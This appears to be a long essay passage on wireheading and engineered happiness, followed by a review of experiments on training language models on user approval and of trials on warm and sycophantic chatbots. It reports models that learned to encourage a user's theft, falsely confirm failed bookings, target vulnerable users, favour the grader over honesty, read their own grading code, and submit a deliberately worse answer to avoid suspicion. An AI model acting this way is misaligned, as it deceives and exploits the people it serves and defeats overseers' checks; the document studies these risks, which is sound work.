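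Heathwood's main reply is that the case may be impossible. He finds it hard to see how you could feel no pleasure if you strongly want something, know that you are getting it, and still want it while you get it. And if the injection is pleasant and harmless, it resembles a morning coffee that you look forward to, and it isn't clear that you are worse off. The evidence that wanting can occur without liking counts against this reply. Heathwood allows that only one sense of "desire" has this connection with pleasure. A desire theorist could therefore deny that cravings are desires, which would rule out the benefit in Parfit's case but not in the Brand-New Life.

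In 1998 the philosopher Christoph Fehige defended a more radical reply, that creating a desire and then satisfying it leaves a person no better off than if she had never had it. On his view, only unsatisfied desires affect how well her life goes, and they make it worse. This still leaves a reason for wireheading, since a machine could improve people's lives by removing the desires it could not satisfy.

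### The case for engineered happiness

Hedonists can accept that plugging in would be good for the person who does it and still explain why people refuse. They can point to status quo bias, fear of an unfamiliar technology, and a sense of duty to those outside the machine. Hedonists may agree that duty is a good reason to refuse, because someone who wants the most happiness for everyone should stay out as long as she can do more good outside, even if only by helping two other people plug in.

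In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the philosopher David Pearce argues for using biotechnology to abolish suffering and replace it with "gradients of bliss". People would still feel better or worse depending on how their lives were going, but even their worst moods would be pleasant. Suppose someone's moods now range from −10 to 10, and the treatment adds 20 to all of them. A quarrel with a friend would still feel worse than a good conversation, so she would still have a reason to make up. She could also keep her job, her tastes and her contact with reality. Pearce rejects wireheading partly because uniform bliss would remove these differences in mood.

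Many people might welcome a change like this. When Hindriks and Douven offered a pill that improved people's overall functioning, 89% were willing to take it, though better functioning is not the same as permanent happiness. But a machine that learned only from behaviour would have no incentive to provide what Pearce wants. Adding 20 to every mood would not change any of a person's choices, so, as in the heroin model, her behaviour would not reveal the difference. The machine would gain more by making its own offers seem better than the alternatives.

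Nozick's later work suggests an objection to Pearce's plan too. Nozick thought people want their emotions to fit the facts, and a parent who felt mildly blissful at a child's funeral would fail to respond to what had happened. Pearce can answer that she would still feel much worse than usual and do everything that grief makes people do. Whether that answer is enough depends on whether grief matters only for its effects.

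Other objections concern how people would come to be happy. If a machine raises a person's mood to improve a score, it takes a decision about her life from her, even if she feels exactly as she would have after learning what the treatment does and choosing it herself. Nozick also thought that people on the experience machine would not make free choices.

Irreversibility matters most when people are unsure which theory of well-being is right. A person who tries a mood treatment for a year and dislikes it loses only that year. But if the treatment also makes her want to continue, she cannot learn from the trial that it was a mistake. If everyone takes it at once, there may be nobody left who wants to correct the mistake.

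In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses how people with few opportunities may stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Most of us would not take these people's contentment as proof that they have enough. Replacing people's desires with ones that are easier to satisfy would produce this kind of contentment deliberately. Adaptation is not always bad, though, since someone whose injury stops her from running may be much better off once she wants other things.

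### Refusing a drug one expects to enjoy

Many people believe that heroin would feel wonderful but don't want to try it, so people don't always pursue what they expect to enjoy most. Someone who has never taken the drug doesn't crave it. She decides based on what she wants now for her children, her work or her health, and she expects heroin to interfere with all of these. For the same reason, Tomasik's machine doesn't fake its own reward. Parfit's case suggests that some reluctance would remain even if the drug were harmless, because people dislike the idea of depending on it.

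A persuasive assistant could probably overcome part of this reluctance, perhaps without lying. If a drug were safe, the assistant could truthfully explain why. In Weijers's survey, about 22 of the 66 students who refused Nozick's machine rejected part of the story, often because they doubted the machine would work as described. If an assistant had persuaded all 22 to accept the machine, acceptance would have risen from 16% to 44%. That is an upper estimate for this one argument, because some of them probably had other reasons they didn't write down.

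The assistant could also avoid presenting Nozick's choice. It could offer a person a slightly stronger mood enhancer every year, and after each step her attachment to the status quo would favour staying on the drug. A preference for reality itself would be harder to argue away, since the students chose reality for Boris even though he would lose a great deal of pleasure. But nobody was trying to change the students' minds. People might also become more suspicious if they knew that the assistant gained from their agreement.

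### What a majority could settle

Even if nearly everyone refused the machine after careful thought, it wouldn't follow that those who accepted it were making a mistake. Most people value wealth, but those who don't aren't necessarily mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a stronger argument, that the best explanation of why so many people care about reality is that it really is good for them. Status quo bias and misunderstandings of the thought experiment weaken this argument because they explain some of the refusals.

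If most people chose to use Nozick's experience machine, that would not prove it was good for them. Nozick held that contact with reality is important "whether or not we desire it", so even a unanimous vote for the machine would not have changed his mind. If everyone refused it, a hedonist could still reply that they were wrong about what was good for them.

Votes matter more in deciding what a machine may do to people. If 42% of adults understood the offer and wanted to enter, that would be a reason to let them, but not to plug in everyone else. The same would be true if 68% wanted to. An assistant also should not rely on a majority it helped to create. Acceptance in these surveys ranged from 10% to 87% depending on the details of the offer, so a system that controlled the offer, the wording and what people's friends had already done could probably produce either answer.

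## Experiments that train language models on user approval

Researchers can partly test whether an assistant would learn to use that kind of control. Since 2024, several groups have rewarded language models for approval to see what the models learn.

### Thumbs up from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its messages from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model to favour replies like those that earned a thumbs up, collected new conversations with it, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising. The four kinds of task were split into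 28 narrower settings, such as gambling and hotel reservations.

In the therapy task, users describe a temptation and give high ratings to a chatbot that supports it. One user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, is thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed.

In the booking task, the model tries to reserve a flight or a table, but the booking tool always returns an error, which the user can't see. Users tend to give low ratings when the model mentions the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.

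In the advice task, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The researchers set up the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience and might then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. In the fourth task, on politics, the model already agreed with users most of the time, and training led it to endorse even their most extreme views.

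These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, which surprised the researchers. Their method samples replies at random and reinforces the ones that score well, with no way to search for a strategy, and the original model almost never gave harmful replies except in some of the advice conversations. Three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

Unlike converting Bob to conspiracy theories, these strategies brought rewards almost immediately, because conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and his co-authors also tried planning horizons of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the model behaved no worse than with one or two. So their results don't test the theorem about long horizons.

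### Picking out the vulnerable users

Few people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal. In a second version of the therapy task, only a vulnerable minority rewarded such encouragement, and everyone else rewarded sound advice. Even when the vulnerable users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them and to give the others appropriate advice.

An example with invented ratings shows how encouraging only vulnerable users can raise a model's average rating. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while everyone else rates them 2 and 7. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average rating is 2.14 when the model encourages everyone and 6.94 when it gives everyone sound advice. It is 7.04 when the model encourages the vulnerable users and gives everyone else sound advice. A company that tracked the average would see it rise by a little over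 1% compared with giving everyone sound advice.

The model needs some way to tell users apart, because with these ratings, encouraging a user earns a better rating on average only if she is more likely than not to be vulnerable. A model with no information about its users would therefore encourage nobody. In the main experiment, a profile described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues worried that this made the task too easy, so they ran further tests in which half the users were vulnerable. In one, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to exploit the difference even faster. They suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model behave more cautiously.

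In another test, vulnerable users and other users opened the conversation in the same way, so the model could distinguish them only by what they said next. It often misclassified them, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

These experiments suggest that an assistant that remembers its users may be able to select susceptible people fairly easily, even if nobody designs it to.

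### Safeguards that changed the method

The researchers tried two ways of keeping the model from exploiting its users, and neither worked reliably.

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the model encouraged harm in the therapy task almost as much as before. But it scored better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, which made it look safer than it was.

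The second safeguard used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, though none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about reservations, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, much as the agent in the apple room got around its penalty for tampering. In the therapy task, the model trained only on conversations that had passed the filter, but these included borderline cases, and from them it sometimes learned to encourage harm consistently.

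Standard tests often missed the problem even without a safeguard. The version that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model on sycophancy and toxicity, because the tests didn't include the cues that triggered its harmful replies. A judge that read the training conversations recognised open encouragement of drug use but was less reliable at spotting subtler nudges.

The researchers also let a trained model write private notes before it answered. In these notes, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to manipulate her for her own benefit. The model may be deceiving people strategically. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reaches an answer, so training may have changed the replies, and the model may only be rationalising them in its notes.

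### Why this is gaming and not tampering

Williams and colleagues considered calling these behaviours "feedback tampering" but chose "feedback gaming" because their models exploit users' ratings without causing any lasting change in what users value. They acknowledge that the behaviour could also be described mathematically as a change in the user's reward function.

The distinction matters for the wireheading argument. The pharmacist wanted to gamble before the conversation began, and the model only gave her permission. The advice task comes closer to changing a person, because an undecided person ends up smoking and enjoying it. But the researchers wrote that enjoyment into the simulation, and the simulated smoker exists for only two turns, too short for a craving to develop.

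People can also reward bad work without anyone exploiting them, so training on their approval can produce an assistant that is bad at its job rather than a skilled manipulator. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) fine-tuned very small models every simulated night, in some cases for a year, on the attempts a judge had accepted that day. In one set of tasks, customers couldn't see whether the assistant had done the job. The judge, a separate model, classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. In a shopping task, an earlier version of the judge counted attempts as successes when customers had politely given up, and three of the five models trained on its judgments collapsed.

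### Competing for an audience

Companies also compete for approval, and a rival's success might push them towards methods they would otherwise avoid. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated people with different biographies chose between them, and training reinforced the more popular version.

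The table gives results for training in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%. GPT-4o checked the messages for misleading content, which meant misrepresenting the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Gain in wins | Misleading before | Misleading after |
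|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to be truthful. The largest relative increase was 189%, for Qwen on social media, but that amounts to about three more misleading posts in every hundred. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading.

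El and Zou describe this as success at the cost of alignment, but the misleading content can't explain most of the success. Llama's sales pitches gained 5.9 points, while only about 0.3% more of them misrepresented the product. Even if each additional false pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, those pitches would account for about 0.3 of the 5.9 points. GPT-4o may have missed some false claims, but it would have had to miss a great many to explain the rest. It seems likelier that the models mostly learned to write more appealing text and became somewhat less accurate as they did so.

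Real people also judged the product descriptions in this experiment. In 925 comparisons between the two versions of Llama, they preferred the trained model's description 520 times, or 56%, so the gain in appeal carried over from simulated customers to human ones. The comparisons don't show whether false claims contributed to this preference, or whether the descriptions changed anyone's tastes.

### Whether training teaches models to seek reward

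All these models learned to win approval, but that doesn't show what they would do if approval and reward required different behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate two goals that usually lead to the same behaviour: doing what the developers or users want, and doing what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work in training.

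The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and give the answer it thought they wanted.

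In the main test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its work without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

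Højmark and colleagues also used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. The trend was clear on short programming problems but mixed on longer, more realistic ones.

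Other evidence suggests that the effect varies a lot between models. Højmark and his co-authors tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a course project that didn't replicate the o3 result in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training.

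The grader in these experiments was software that checks code, and the o3 versions often followed it against users' wishes. Such a model would have no reason to make people happy unless their happiness affected its score. If users' approval were the score, the same tendency would support premise 1, that the system does whatever maximises apparent satisfaction. Nobody has run the test on a model that learned mainly from users' ratings. Højmark and colleagues caution that a model may attend to graders when it writes code but in conversation rely on rougher habits of pleasing people.

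In December 2026, van der Weij and co-authors from several AI companies and research groups proposed a mathematical framework for explaining why such traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces the framework as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This would let researchers test explanations they have mostly debated in words.

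One possible explanation is the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a toy model of training, suggests that more diverse tasks make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of problem, with 100 problems of each kind. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward on 100 problems, but working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on all 10,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is diverse enough. By the same reasoning, an assistant trained on ratings from many kinds of conversation might acquire a general habit of pleasing users, because no other habit would earn high ratings in so many of them.

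### From flattery to altering the reward

A model that seeks reward might eventually interfere with the process that computes it. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether models could progress from flattery to tampering with their own reward. Williams and colleagues note that the study used a carefully designed sequence of training tasks, and that tampering was very rare even with this sequence.

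Later cases are more worrying, but most involve coding rather than flattery. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 found and read the program that graded them in up to a third of attempts on some tests. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Reading a grading program or stealing the answers is cheating, but it doesn't change the reward function. These cases don't show that a model that learns to flatter will go on to rewrite its own reward.

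### What the researchers built in

Williams and colleagues chose the simulated users' weaknesses themselves, so their results can't show how common those weaknesses are in real users. They reply that only a few real users need to share them for the problem to matter. That is a fair point, since 2% of a billion users would be 20 million people. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users also suggests that the problem occurs outside simulations. But real users also change their minds, compare notes and complain when they find out that a booking was never made.

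The experiments provide less evidence about premise 3, that influencing people is easier than serving them. The booking tool never worked, so the model couldn't earn a good rating by making the booking. Vulnerable therapy users gave low ratings to sound advice because of their instructions. The researchers had set up both tasks so that exploiting the user was the easiest way to score well. They found that a simple training method quickly leads even a model with safety training to such a strategy, and that the model can use it on some users and not others.

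It is hard to say how larger models would change the results. A stronger model might exploit people more skilfully, or it might serve them well more easily and so gain less by exploiting them. In the booking task, for example, a stronger model might have found another way to make the reservation.

Experiments with people give some support to premise 2, that a system can influence what registers as satisfaction. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing human raters that wrong answers were right. Those raters misjudged the answers, but they still wanted correct ones. El and Zou's human participants only chose between pairs of product descriptions, and Højmark and colleagues tested no human users. None of these experiments shows a model changing what real people value. To detect such a change, researchers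 would have to measure what the same people want before and after weeks of using an assistant, and compare them with people who used a different one or none.

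## Trials that measure what engaging products do to people

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday, and asked about their interest in AI companionship before and after. Each person talked to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and past experiences, and expressed personal interest in the user. The coldest was formal and avoided anything like friendship.

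The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal activity partway through its computation. A written instruction to be warm would have been unreliable, because users can talk a model out of it. The researchers trained the vector on pairs of warm and distant replies to the same messages. They then made five versions of the model. Adding the full vector gave the warmest version, and subtracting it gave the coldest. The other three added half the vector, subtracted half, or left it out.

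The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their feelings and personal lives and the other half to debate British policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. The figures are averages over the month or answers given at the end of it, except in the first two rows.

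| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Helpful | no clear difference |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +6 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14 |
| Believing that AI systems are conscious | +5 |

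The warm versions lost more than half their advantage in engagement. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3.2 points over 19 sessions, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session, or about 3.6 in total. People growing to like the cold versions therefore explains slightly more of the change than people tiring of the warm ones.

Sadness at the end of each week, by contrast, rose by about two points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of wanting from liking, as can happen in addiction. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good, so they may have been rating that loss rather than the end of another week. Sadness at a parting is also different from a drive to seek something out. The schedule fixed how often people talked to the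 model, so the trial can't show how much they would have chosen to use it.

One measure asked participants to give up some time: at the end, they could finish at once or stay longer, unpaid, to say goodbye to the AI. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than those who left. On average, though, the warm versions did not clearly get more goodbyes than the cold ones.

The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell over the month. For 23% of them, liking fell while sadness rose, a pattern that would suggest dependence. But a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance if the two trends were unrelated and each was as likely to rise as to fall. The comparison between versions is better evidence. The warm versions produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, and about one for every 11 when the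 conversations were also about feelings.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked when warmth was at half strength, and the warmest version put some people off. This limits how much a company could gain by making its assistant friendlier. But the researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that warmth was rising by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was at a little over a quarter strength, not far below the peak.

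None of this made people measurably better off. Conversations with the warm versions improved people's mood slightly more than those with the cold versions, but that benefit shrank over the month. The difference in emotional health, a combined score for well-being, anxiety and depression, was almost exactly zero. The margin of error was about 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial would probably have detected even a modest benefit. The warm versions had no detectable effect on loneliness and social connection either.

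People who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had only one session suggests that the policy debates helped a little and the emotional conversations had no effect. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of them.

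Of these measures, interest in future AI companionship comes closest to capturing a change in what people want. A month of using the warm versions raised it by six points, while a single session had no clear effect. However, the researchers questioned the month-long group on its last day with the model, and the single-session group after a month without it. Some of the difference may therefore come from how recently people had talked to the AI, and it is unknown whether the extra interest would have lasted through a month's break.

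### Training on first impressions

Developers usually train assistants on ratings of short, separate conversations. These ratings resemble the first session of the trial, when warmth was most appealing, so they would overstate its value.

Suppose making an assistant warmer also makes it less accurate, and users take off six points (an invented figure) for the errors. The warm assistant still wins by 11 − 6 = 5 points in the first session, but by the twentieth it loses by two. A company that trained on first impressions would choose the assistant that its regular users like less. The loss of accuracy is plausible because the steering vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score on standard tests rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest, though both settings were more extreme than any in the month-long trial.

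Waiting for later ratings would reduce this error but not remove the incentive. After twenty sessions, people still found the warm versions four points more engaging. A company that trained on a month of ratings would still make its assistant fairly warm, and its users would be sadder when they had to stop. If the company rewarded the assistant for users' interest in coming back, it might favour warmth more strongly, since the warm versions increased people's interest in AI companionship even as the gap in engagement shrank.

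### Assistants that take the user's side

Besides being warm, an assistant can please people by telling them they are right. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from an internet forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Eleven leading models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average.

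They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. On seven-point scales, those who talked to a sycophantic AI were about one point more convinced that they were right than those whose AI disagreed with them, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply.

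In the live conversations, participants rated the flattering AI's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that trained an AI on these ratings would reward the flattery that made people less willing to apologise.

A friendly, human-sounding tone influenced people's judgements of the quarrel no more than a neutral one did. People who believed an AI had written the advice trusted it less than people who believed a person had, but it influenced their judgements just as much.

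The main weakness is that the other AI took the opposite side, so the gap between the groups combines the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral answers, but people often read them as agreement.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with this by using a second model to remove approving language from the neutral assistant's answers. Their experiment also ran longer, for three weeks. The 1,364 participants, all in the United States, either had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. The dilemmas involved doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that approval could do some harm.

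People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one. The sycophantic AI's users were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Both effects are about 0.2 standard deviations. For satisfaction, this means that a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

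The sycophantic AI did not make people spend less time with others, feel less understood by them, or become less humble about their own opinions. It also did not change their emotional well-being compared with the other assistants. The drop in satisfaction needs to be replicated, because the researchers examined many outcomes and had classed this one in advance as exploratory.

If the drop is real, it suggests that an assistant can win users without serving them better, because the alternatives have come to seem worse. In the statistical analysis, satisfaction was lower where people felt almost as understood by the AI as by the humans in their lives. The experiment did not reward the assistant for this, but a company that measured only how often people returned would count it as success.

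In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three assistants for three turns each, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. Just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

The longer trials found opposite trends in how well people felt the AI understood them. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, that feeling grew over the weeks, most of all with the sycophantic version. In Kirk's trial it declined in every group, and fastest with the warm versions. The trials used different models, and half of Kirk's participants were arguing about policy, but nobody has tested whether these differences explain the opposite results. The direction of the trend matters for forecasts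 because the AI's appeal is much less dangerous if it fades by itself than if it grows.

### Loneliness and heavy use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran an earlier trial with ChatGPT, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the 28 days. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, making nine groups of about 109 people each.

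The first full report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), described small differences between the groups. For example, after adjusting for time spent using the chatbot, people assigned a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely at the end than people assigned a text one. A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. The revision is the better guide because the early differences were only a few hundredths of a point on four- or five-point scales, and they depended on adjusting for time spent, which the assigned condition had affected.

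People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, about 11% more than the 5.6 minutes for people with the neutral voice. The engaging voice would have looked like the better product based on usage alone, but there was no detectable difference between the groups in loneliness, social contact or dependence.

The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and saw less of other people. This result got the most attention, but it did not come from random assignment. Heavy use might cause loneliness, or lonely people might talk to chatbots more. The researchers controlled for loneliness at the start, but events during the month, such as a break-up, could still have increased both loneliness and chatbot use. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether people would have done better without it.

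beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a 2026 study that instead compared a supportive chatbot with an unfamiliar human peer. As the title indicates, the stranger helped more with loneliness.

### Influence that people notice but do not resist

So far the assistants have influenced people mostly by being pleasant, but an assistant can also use what it knows about someone to choose its arguments. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three anonymous drug-company stocks as long-term investments. The researchers chose stocks whose real market data supported several different rankings. Each person then discussed the choice with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and ranked the stocks again.

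For half the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values, while using the same evidence and making the same recommendation as it did with everyone else. With tailoring, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. Tailoring roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking, though the sample was small and the true multiple could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.4. Matching the AI's speaking style to the person's personality made no reliable difference.

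People noticed the tailoring and said it had influenced them more, but they changed their rankings anyway. Their ratings of the AI didn't detectably change on any of seven measures, including trust, likeability and the quality of its answers. People whose initial rankings differed most from the AI's moved most towards it, even though they thought its advice less correct.

An assistant that learned from ratings would gain little from tailoring its arguments in this way, because its ratings would stay about the same, but one that learned from accepted recommendations, as Cursor's Tab did, would gain a great deal. Asking users what they think of an assistant would therefore be a poor way to find out whether it is steering them.

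However, the task made people easy to influence. Participants had no reason to care about three unnamed companies, and any ranking of them was defensible. They also had good reason to listen, since the tailored arguments may have raised points that mattered to them. Changing someone's opinion of a stock is also very different from changing what they want money for.

Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. For the 2025 paper *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points to the shift in people's opinions. If that trend continued, a model trained with a thousand times the computing power would shift opinions by about five points more.

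Training models specifically to persuade increased their effect by up to about half, so how developers train a model may matter more than its size. Training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Rahman and colleagues note that large studies of this kind have found that personalisation matters less than training and prompting, and that much of the persuasive effect comes from relevant facts and evidence. A superintelligence might know far better which facts would move a given person, but we can't tell how much that would add from a trend across today's models.

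### Heavy use without much benefit on social media

Social media companies have optimised for engagement for much longer than chatbot developers, and economists have run large experiments on whether social media benefits its users. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to give it up for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts. People in this group gained about an hour a day, knew less about the news, and reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

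Revealed preference implies that people who turn down $50 to leave Facebook for a month value a month of using it at more than $50. The experiment suggests that many of them would have felt slightly better without it. But their refusal may reflect benefits that a well-being questionnaire doesn't measure, such as news and invitations, so it isn't necessarily a mistake.

Allcott tested more directly for self-control problems in *Digital Addiction*, a 2022 paper with Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. When people got an app that let them set daily limits on their own phone use, they cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%, although nobody paid them to. *Digital Addiction* estimates that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, but that figure depends on the paper's model of habits and temptation. The limits are simpler evidence, because someone who uses an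 app and also locks herself out of it has revealed conflicting preferences, as Kleinberg's model of an impulsive and a reflective self would predict.

People can also be stuck on a platform because others use it, even if they don't lack self-control. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a 2023 study of American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Staying was reasonable for each student while the others stayed, even though the average student would have preferred that nobody used the platform. Data on individual behaviour would show only the preference for staying. People might keep using AI assistants for the same reason if their friends and colleagues came to rely on them.

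In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared ways of ranking posts on Twitter (now X). The platform's own algorithm, which ranked posts by predicted engagement, showed users more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other side than a feed with the newest posts first. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked. Stated preferences were a better target here, because ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility, though it may also have shown people less from those who disagreed with them.

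These experiments are good evidence that people don't always benefit from the products they use, but much weaker evidence about whether platforms change what people want. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that someone who keeps choosing the same content may have always liked it or come to like it through seeing it. An experiment that removes a platform for a month can't distinguish the two. Li and colleagues also warn that averages can hide opposite effects. They cite a study that linked social media use to better moods for some adolescents, worse moods for others, and no difference for the rest.

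### The distance from here to wireheading

A wireheaded person would give nearly the highest rating to whatever the machine supplied, and would give up most other things for it. The largest effect in Kirk's month-long trial was 14 points out of 100, on how people saw the AI rather than on what they wanted. Typical effects on attachment and future plans were about six points. Nobody in these trials resembled the woman who neglected her family to stimulate her own brain, but the researchers would have had to stop if anyone had.

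In Kirk's trial, people's sense of the AI as a friend formed within the first week and then stayed level. In the three-week trial, the shift in where people would take their problems also appeared early and then persisted. Neither looks like a steady drift, so it would be a mistake to estimate a year's effect by multiplying six points a month by twelve. But a month is too short to reveal a slow change in someone's ambitions or friendships, and people now use assistants for years, with a memory feature that most participants did not have.

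Most of these results also come from questionnaires. People who have spent weeks with a flattering assistant may use the rating scale differently, or may have guessed what the study was about. The other results mostly concern small decisions, such as whether to say goodbye or how to rank three stocks. How people spent their own time and money months later would be stronger evidence of a lasting change in preferences.

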